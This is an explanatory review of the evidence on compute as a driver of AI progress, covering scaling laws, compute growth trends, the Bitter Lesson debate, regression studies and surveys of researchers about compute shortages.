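# Compute as a driver of AI progress: what researchers say and what the evidence shows

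## What is compute, and how could it drive AI progress?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step, over many examples, until the network's outputs fit the patterns in the data. Training a large language model takes so much arithmetic that companies fill whole data centres with specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress in the most advanced systems. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress is due to compute, partly because they use the word "compute" for several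 things.

### Operations, hours and money

"Compute" can mean hardware or the work it does. That work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The compute used in a training run is given as a total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second.

A language model's training compute is easy to estimate. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann,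 Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) described Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The number of operations in a training run can be converted into chip time and cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) divide the total FLOP by the number of operations one chip actually completes in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. For Nvidia's H800, a graphics processing unit (GPU), they use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume that pre-training, the long first stage of training, uses 15 to 35 per cent of that peak, and that renting the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent of peak and $2 an hour, a run of Chinchilla's size would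 take about 660,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.3 million.

Analysts often measure fleets of chips in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after another Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These counts can misrepresent a fleet's capacity to serve users, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. *Our latest work* reports that, by one Epoch AI index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for raw 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

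### Three uses, three routes to progress

Training compute is the computation used to train a model. When developers use more of it to train a larger network, to train on more data or to do both, the model's predictions improve in a fairly regular way.

Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train the models they release. A method that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes before using it in an expensive training run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this point in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final training runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies,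 Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed. Better algorithms are partly a product of compute, which makes it hard to credit progress to one or the other.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts. For ordinary chatbots, it was long little more than a running cost. Reasoning models changed that because they generate intermediate steps before the final answer and do better on hard problems when they generate more of them. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from additional inference compute and from training after the first stage, though they add that longer reasoning can be irrelevant or repetitive. Much of reinforcement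 learning also consists of inference, because the model produces many attempts and training rewards the good ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

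L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word a person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

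The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They traced the error to rounding and to an optimisation routine that had stopped too early. The corrected constants imply that the best use of a compute budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used a ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

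With these constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the following losses. Each row has ten times the compute of the row above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 | 0.240 |
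| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.159 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 | 0.106 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 0.070 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that still lies above E, so each reduction is about a third smaller than the one before. The first step in the table lowers the loss by 0.240. After that, a second reduction of the same size would require more than fifty times as much compute, and a third would take the loss below E, which is impossible with any amount of compute.

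The third decimal place is not reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on E and a very large one on B, and the last two rows are for models larger than any in the original experiments. The form of the equation may also need revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a modified law on several collections of training runs, and the modified law mostly has smaller errors. On one full collection, the error in predicting larger models fell from 1.48 to 0.47, but on the most distant predictions it fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. An older formula, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), has no floor. Loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to a power of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11 per cent, and the absolute gain again shrinks each time.

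Loss also does not directly measure what users care about. Chinchilla used roughly the same amount of training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula predicts a difference of only 0.026 between their losses. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Diminishing returns in loss are well established within the range researchers have tested, but returns in usefulness may not diminish at the same rate.

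### Algorithms, data, talent and funding

Gopher and Chinchilla also illustrate algorithmic progress, in the sense of better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. DeepMind had learned to divide a compute budget better between model size and training data. According to the corrected formula, a well-balanced model would need about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach Gopher's loss, half of what Gopher used.

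Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If training compute rises fivefold while methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises tenfold. This calculation is accurate only when the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, and often it is not. For a model of 15 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens was already the balanced amount, so DeepMind's discovery would have saved no compute at that size, but it saved more as models got larger. Methods like this, whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute, are called scale-dependent innovations.

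Data enters the scaling law directly as D, and compute cannot stand in for it. Suppose a developer has 200 billion tokens and no more. The formula then sets a limit of 1.970 however large the network becomes, which is worse than the last row of the table. (The formula assumes that the model sees each token about once, so it leaves out whatever a developer might gain by repeating text or generating it artificially.)

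The formula has no term for talent, but researchers invent the methods and decide which experiments to run. Funding buys both people and chips, and at present mostly chips. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to press reporting cited in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That gap in spending does not prove that compute contributes ten times as much to progress, since an input can be expensive even if a shortage of another would slow progress more.

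### How fast training compute is growing

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a newer estimate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, a tenfold increase, which is one row of the table above, takes about 17 months.

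Small differences in the assumed period greatly change projections of compute growth. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so the two figures look like the same trend over different periods.

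Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold rate. Longer training runs have also contributed. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

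The trend has had at least one conspicuous exception, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT generation, and Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as a break with that practice. Bengio and colleagues think GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests. A company can evidently make progress for a while without a larger training run, though OpenAI's total spending on compute kept rising.

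### Three claims that people confuse

People who say that compute drives AI progress may mean that compute is the binding constraint on a given project, so that more compute would currently help the project more than an increase in any other input. The person running the project is well placed to judge this. A doctoral student with two GPUs may be right that compute is the obstacle, even in a year when the field's largest gains come from an idea that needs little compute.

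They may instead mean that compute explains the field's past progress. The better way to test this is to compare models over time and estimate how much worse the later ones would have been with the compute of the earlier ones. Asking researchers what they lack is a poor test, because they choose projects that fit the hardware they have and may then report no shortage. Epoch AI's view that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale" is a claim of this kind, though "scale" here includes data and electric power as well as compute.

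The boldest claim is that more compute alone will produce future progress. Past growth in compute came with more data, better methods and more researchers, so the correlation between compute and progress cannot show what more compute would do if the others stayed the same. For example, more compute would soon do very little for the developer with only 200 billion tokens.

Writers often make these claims together without distinguishing them. The IAPS essay calls compute "a major bottleneck for AI" and, in the same sentence, "strongly correlated with progress in the field". The bottleneck concerns what projects lack today, while the correlation describes past progress, so either could hold without the other. The essay is more careful about the future, acknowledging that nobody knows whether the correlation will continue, though it has held for over a decade.

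## What is the case that compute has been the main driver?

The claim that compute drives AI progress predates today's language models by decades. According to *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling AI automation, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all expected that machines would need roughly the computing power of a human brain to match human intelligence. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of his day. Under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, closing that gap would take about 40 years, so machine vision should rival human vision by about 2016. Image recognition did improve sharply between 2011 and 2015, which makes Moravec's date a good guess. But the networks responsible also relied on designs and labelled images that did not exist in 1976,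 so we can't tell from the forecast's accuracy how much of the gain came from hardware.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known version of the claim is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that because the price of computation falls exponentially, far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Yet most researchers, he says, work as if the amount were fixed. If it were, the natural way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. Sutton accepts that doing this helps for a while.

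Sutton claims that building human knowledge into programs stops helping because it makes them complicated and they gain little from extra computation. Working on them also takes researchers' time away from methods that would gain more, which are search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data. Sutton concludes that these general methods win in the long run "by a large margin".

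His evidence is a set of historical cases. In 1997 a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Vision researchers used to design programs to find edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

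The cases fit the conclusion, but Sutton chose them to support it, and he does not count the compute-heavy methods that failed. The cases also support a claim about which methods to work on, rather than about how much of the progress came from hardware. Researchers had to invent self-play and the statistical models that won in speech recognition. Sutton's argument could be right even if new algorithms produced half the gains, as long as those algorithms made good use of compute.

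### The replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, in which he mainly attacks the premise that the winning methods did without human knowledge. People designed convolution, for example, using their knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the architecture, design the training procedure, and collect and label the data. In his view, deep learning has moved the human work elsewhere without changing the amount much. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks's central point to be that search and learning succeeded because of human design choices, so the famous successes were never pure search and learning.

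This objection is strong against the view that compute alone drove progress. It is weaker against Sutton's advice, because he wants researchers to build in general assumptions, and convolution is far more general than a rule about what edges look like.

Brooks also disputed Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper. Moore's law was slowing, he wrote, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. But compute kept growing after 2019 because developers spent more, which neither man had stressed. Sutton's prediction has therefore held up better than his explanation of it. Brooks's demand that researchers consider a method's total cost has become more pressing, because spending cannot keep growing at its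 recent pace for long.

TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects to how Sutton judges success. Sutton dismisses problem-specific knowledge because it does not lead to a general problem-solver, although it may be the best way to solve the problem at hand. A company that wants a working product has no reason to wait for a more general method. This is a fair point about what AI research is for, but it does not contradict Sutton's account of AI's history.

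### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Sutton gave no figures, but OpenAI had published some the year before in *AI and compute* (2018). Its researchers estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. They either counted the operations in each network or multiplied chip time by an assumed rate of use. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 7 per cent. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (An earlier version of the text, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months.) From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

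OpenAI called compute "a key component of AI progress", but its analysis measured only compute. OpenAI named algorithms and data as the other two factors and said both are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also listed recent results that needed only modest amounts of compute. The trend shows how fast compute grew but cannot show how much it contributed to progress.

The trend also did not last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable, and a simple calculation supports him. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. At constant prices, tenfold annual growth would have raised the hardware cost of a single run from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

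Later, larger datasets showed slower growth than OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. One, quoted in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), shows compute doubling every six months between 2010 and 2022, and every ten months for a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also cites six months for the preceding decade, and the current estimate for frontier language models is 5.2 months. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling multiplies compute about 200,000 times, and a six-month doubling about 1,000 times. OpenAI fitted its line to only 15 points, the last of which were game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, and a few such points can change the slope a great deal. Its broader finding has held up, since compute did grow much faster than Moore's law after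 about 2010.

### How much performance does compute explain?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared compute with results. They collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and in each domain they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the performance gain associated with ten times as much compute. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that every system lay exactly on the line.

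| Domain | Gain with ten times the compute | Data points | R² | R² for changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

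Elo is a rating system for games, in which a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 per cent against them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement, so in most of these domains it matters at least as much as everything else combined.

In all five domains, steady gains required exponentially growing compute. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The compute used in chess rose by 38 per cent a year. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase, that growth would yield about 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 points a year by which programs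 actually improved. If compute stopped growing, most of that improvement would stop too, unless better methods took its place.

Some rows of the table rest on much weaker evidence than others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers on protein folding but found usable compute figures for only five systems. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped three for lack of good data. For BP, the remaining company, they first removed a time trend, reasoning that wells get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the 85 per cent is a share of what was left.

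A bigger problem is that two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on changes from one observation to the next (last column). The gain in Go held up fairly well, at 209 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In chess the gain fell from 242 points to 93, and compute explained only 3 per cent of the variation. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They point out that the test is severe because it counts only immediate effects, while programmers may take years to make full use of a new machine. Even so, the high figures in the fourth column are due in large part to shared upward trends.

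For this reason they base their causal claim on engineering experiments instead. Before the US weather agency buys a faster computer, for example, its staff can let a forecast that has to be ready in one hour run for two and see whether it improves. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it does not show what share of several decades of progress is due to compute. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. That is weaker evidence, since the spending shows only that the buyers believed the computers would help.

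### A model that includes researchers

The regressions above have no separate term for people. Douglas and Verstyuk include one, using a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, and A is a catch-all for productivity. K is the stock of computing power, estimated from US investment in computers, converted into operations per second and adjusted for old machines going out of use. L is the number of researchers, measured by the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States.

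With these exponents, doubling compute (K) alone raises output by 15 per cent, while doubling the number of researchers (L) alone raises it by 74 per cent. Compute can still contribute more to growth because it grows much faster. If compute doubles every two years, the number of researchers would have to double every eight years to contribute as much. In this sense, Douglas and Verstyuk confirm that Moore's law has been the dominant factor, but they argue that other writers have underrated the researchers.

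In the model, if compute doubles every two years and its exponent is one fifth, its contribution to output doubles only every ten years. AI papers and patents doubled at about that rate over five decades, but results on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model predicts. This is probably because K, the model's measure of compute, covers all computing and assumes that AI's share of it stayed constant. Nvidia's revenue, a rough stand-in for AI's share, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. If the compute devoted to AI doubled every six months instead, the same exponent would make output double every 2.5 years, close to the benchmark rate.

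However, Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponent on the accounts of American research and development organisations, not on AI's own record. In theory, firms in a competitive market pay each input a share of revenue equal to its exponent. Employees receive about 80 per cent of the value these organisations add, so Douglas and Verstyuk gave labour 0.8 and compute 0.2. They consider it a strength that they did not tune the number to fit the results, and the fit is reasonable. But the exponent depends heavily on whose accounts one uses. At OpenAI, where compute reportedly costs nearly ten times as much as salaries and about half of it goes to research and development, the same reasoning would give compute about 0.8 and labour about 0.2. The model shows that compute can play a large role even if its exponent is small, but not that the exponent is small at the companies that now train the largest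 models.

### The hardware lottery

The kind of hardware matters as well as the amount of compute. The title of *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) refers to cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery". By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to correct a network's parameters, yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Neural networks require huge matrix multiplications, and ordinary processors were badly suited to these because they handled instructions largely one after another and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple operations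 at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two conventional cores and four graphics processors, and most of that change would not show up in a count of operations alone.

This history supports the view that compute drives progress, since the ideas could not succeed until suitable hardware existed. But it also weakens Sutton's inference that search and learning are better methods because they win in the long run. A method can also win because it suits the chips of its time. Programs that used hand-written logical rules had the same advantage earlier, when they suited the popular programming languages.

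The effect may have grown stronger, because companies now design chips around the operations that neural networks already use. Hooker points to capsule networks, a type of vision model that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware built for them. Hooker acknowledges this difficulty and notes that we can recognise neural networks' earlier loss in the lottery only because they later won. Her argument gives a good reason to doubt that all of today's losing ideas are bad, but we can't use it to identify the good ones.

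She also doubted in 2020 that ever-larger networks would remain worth the money. Between two versions of an image classifier called Inception, the parameter count nearly doubled, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, while accuracy rose only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. She compared pursuing human-level intelligence through larger networks to building a ladder to the moon. She was right about diminishing returns, which the scaling laws also show. But scaling has taken AI a good deal further than her essay might have led readers to expect, and companies have been willing to pay for it.

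### Inputs that rise together

All of this evidence has the same difficulty. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes training compute as a key driver of recent breakthroughs and presents it next to investment, research activity and performance, which are all growing exponentially. Any of these would correlate with performance. A little algebra shows how serious this is. Suppose that performance P depends on training compute C and on the efficiency of methods E, both measured relative to the same starting year:

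P = a log C + b log E

Training compute grows about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If both trends are perfectly steady, log E is always 0.68 times log C, and the equation becomes:

P = (a + 0.68b) log C

If compute and performance both grow at steady rates, someone who compares only those two will find a perfect fit and credit compute with all of the progress, even if compute did nothing. More years of data would not help as long as both trends stay steady. Real growth rates vary, which helps statisticians separate the effect of compute from other causes, but often not by much.

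New methods can also lead researchers to use more compute. Go programs improved greatly in 2006 with the Monte Carlo tree search algorithm. Two years later, the developers of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, because they now had a method that could use them. A regression of playing strength on compute attributes the resulting improvement to compute, even though it began with a new algorithm.

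The best way to separate the effects of different inputs is to change one and hold the others fixed. Chess programmers can do this because old programs still run. Thompson and colleagues report one such test, which found that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would play at Kasparov's level. To reach that level, IBM's Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. Hardware and software evidently both matter a great deal, even though the regression left only 12 per cent of the variation in chess performance unexplained by compute.

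Protein folding allows the opposite test, with the software fixed and the compute increased. The group behind Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, ran its program with different amounts of compute. On the hardest type of problem, ten times the compute raised the score by 3 per cent according to the text of Thompson and colleagues' paper, and by about a tenth of that according to their regression table. Even the higher figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the table above, which compares different systems over several years. Much of that larger gain probably came from better software introduced alongside the extra compute. However, this is only one program, and others may make better use of more compute.

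Scaling-law experiments apply the same principle to language models and clearly show that more compute reduces error when the method stays the same. Estimating compute's share of historical progress also requires measuring how much the methods improved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early attempt and found that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that neither is negligible over any meaningful period.

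A sudden change of pace can also help separate the effects of inputs that usually rise together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Training compute does not obviously explain the acceleration, because Epoch AI fits a single trend of fivefold annual growth to frontier training compute from 2020 onwards. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which points to new methods as a cause. But these methods also use a lot of compute, much of it at inference, so total compute may have accelerated even if training compute did not. This is hard to check because OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, as electrical power. Epoch AI's series of those figures begins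 at the end of 2023, only a few months before the acceleration.

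## Do AI researchers say that compute limits their own work?

The most detailed survey on whether compute limits AI researchers' work was run mainly in June 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Respondents had rejected projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Yet three quarters of them had at least sometimes changed a project because they were short of compute, and the heaviest users worried most about getting enough. The survey predates the rush into large language models that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

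### Who answered

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET found people who build or study AI in the United States. CSET's main list had 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, worked at a US institution when they published, and had an email address. Most were academics, so CSET added people from LinkedIn who worked as AI or machine learning engineers, or in technical jobs at one of 46 AI start-ups. It picked about 5,000 of these LinkedIn profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

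CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses and used both. Of the people who finished, 274 (67 per cent) worked in academia, 120 (29 per cent) in industry and 14 (3 per cent) in government. Of the 120 in industry, 84 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Respondents could name more than one field, and the most common were computer vision (151) and natural language processing (143), the part of AI that deals with human language.

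Gelles and colleagues do not state how many people CSET invited, so the response rate is uncertain. The two lists add up to 31,066 people. If CSET wrote to all of them, 1.7 per cent responded, including those who stopped partway. CSET may have written to only some of them, since it ran pilot surveys to estimate the likely response, and in that case the rate was higher.

With a rate anywhere near that low, the people who answered could differ a good deal from those who didn't. Researchers frustrated by a slow computing cluster have a reason to answer questions about compute, which would make the shortage look worse than it is, but some of the heaviest use could be missing because employers who keep their hardware secret give their staff a reason not to respond. We can't tell which effect was larger. CSET also collected 47 responses through its networks and left them out of the main analysis.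 Adding them does not change the core results, but people reached through networks may not resemble those who ignored an email.

Gelles and colleagues suggest that the sample covers many kinds of university, since only 35 per cent of the 423 university email domains belonged to institutions ranked in the world's top 50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted the domains of everyone invited, including people who did not answer, and counted each domain once however many researchers used it.

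### What projects lack

CSET asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to progress in their field. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. Respondents rated each factor separately, so they could give all three high ratings.

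The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence about what limits research, because hardly any research succeeds without skilled people and the respondents were partly rating themselves. An input can also be essential without being scarce. If a team has all the skills it needs but waits weeks for GPUs, compute is what limits its work, even though its members might rate talent higher.

CSET came closer to measuring scarcity when it asked respondents to imagine that the budget of their current or latest project had doubled. About half (52 per cent) said they would first hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The figure for people combines two answers, one for researchers and one for programmers or engineers, but even if they had split it equally, each would have had 26 per cent, still more than compute.

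A more serious problem is that many academics do not pay for compute out of project money. In the survey, 82 per cent of academics used machines on their own institution's premises, and 46 per cent used nothing else. The institution has usually paid for those machines already. A professor who puts up with a long queue for the university's cluster may still spend extra grant money on a student, because grants normally pay for students. The question therefore probably understates how much academics would value more compute, though the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

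CSET also asked how often, over the past two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects significantly more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. Lack of compute had led 76 per cent to revise a project at least sometimes, while 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

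One possible explanation for these two figures is that researchers can work around a shortage of compute more easily than a shortage of data or people. With half the GPUs they wanted, they can train a smaller model, compare it with fewer alternatives or repeat the experiment fewer times. If the data doesn't exist, or nobody is free to do the work, there may be no smaller version of the project. CSET did not test this explanation, but it would explain why compute shortages change projects more often than they prevent them.

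### What a shortage costs

An earlier survey of language-processing researchers shows that revising a project can still do damage. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the survey, which ran from 12 to 29 July 2021. Lee, Puerto and colleagues emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society, and advertised the survey on Twitter. They received responses from 312 people, none of them in Africa. Of the respondents, 38.5 per cent were students, 34.3 per cent were academic postdocs or heads of research groups, and 24.7 per cent worked in industry.

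In the year before the survey, a lack of compute stopped 57.4 per cent of respondents from running an experiment that was important to one of their projects. Another 36.2 per cent had not had this problem, and the rest were unsure. About a third thought that more compute would often or always have made the community value their work more, for example by accepting a paper it had rejected.

A lack of compute can also hurt researchers in peer review. Over the previous three years, reviewers had asked 30.1 per cent of respondents for experiments they could not afford, and most of the people who judged this criticism thought it unjustified. One of CSET's respondents complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when a lack of compute is the reason there are so few. These judgments may be biased, since researchers rarely think a critical review is fair, but even a fair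 request is a problem for an author who can't pay for the experiment.

A shortage of compute also makes it harder to check other people's work. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 34.3 per cent of respondents said that lack of compute had often or always stopped them from reproducing an earlier result, and another 41.4 per cent said it sometimes had. Students reported this problem significantly more often than researchers at large companies. Three quarters of all respondents said they would benefit if developers released small versions of their models along with the large ones.

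The survey does not show that compute was the main constraint, because Lee and colleagues did not ask about data or staff in the same way. They also call it "by no means a representative study". It included questions about the environmental cost of language research, about which 56 per cent of respondents were moderately or very concerned, and it may have attracted people who already thought the field used too much compute. Still, a shortage that blocks important experiments for anything like half of a field's researchers is a real limit on their work, even if they lack something else more.

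### Universities and companies

CSET's survey provides mixed evidence on whether academics have less compute than industry researchers. CSET asked respondents how much their most compute-intensive project of the past five years had cost and how many GPU-hours it had used. Academics had spent significantly less, but there was no significant difference in GPU-hours.

Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more than the cost figures. More people could give them (332, against 261 for cost), academics often get discounts on rented computers, and someone who uses a university cluster may put the cost at zero. The last two are good reasons to think that spending understates academic compute use. But GPU-hours are also a flawed measure because, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge, one chip can do as much computation in an hour as another does in several.

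The difference can be large. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how fast various chips train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. At the measured speeds, the full training run would take 370 days on one RTX 3090, a desktop GPU that cost $1,300, and 72 days on one A100, a data-centre GPU that cost $19,000. An academic with RTX 3090s and an engineer with A100s could therefore report the same number of GPU-hours even though the engineer had done about five times as much computation. This might explain much of the gap in spending, but CSET's comparison doesn't show whether it does.

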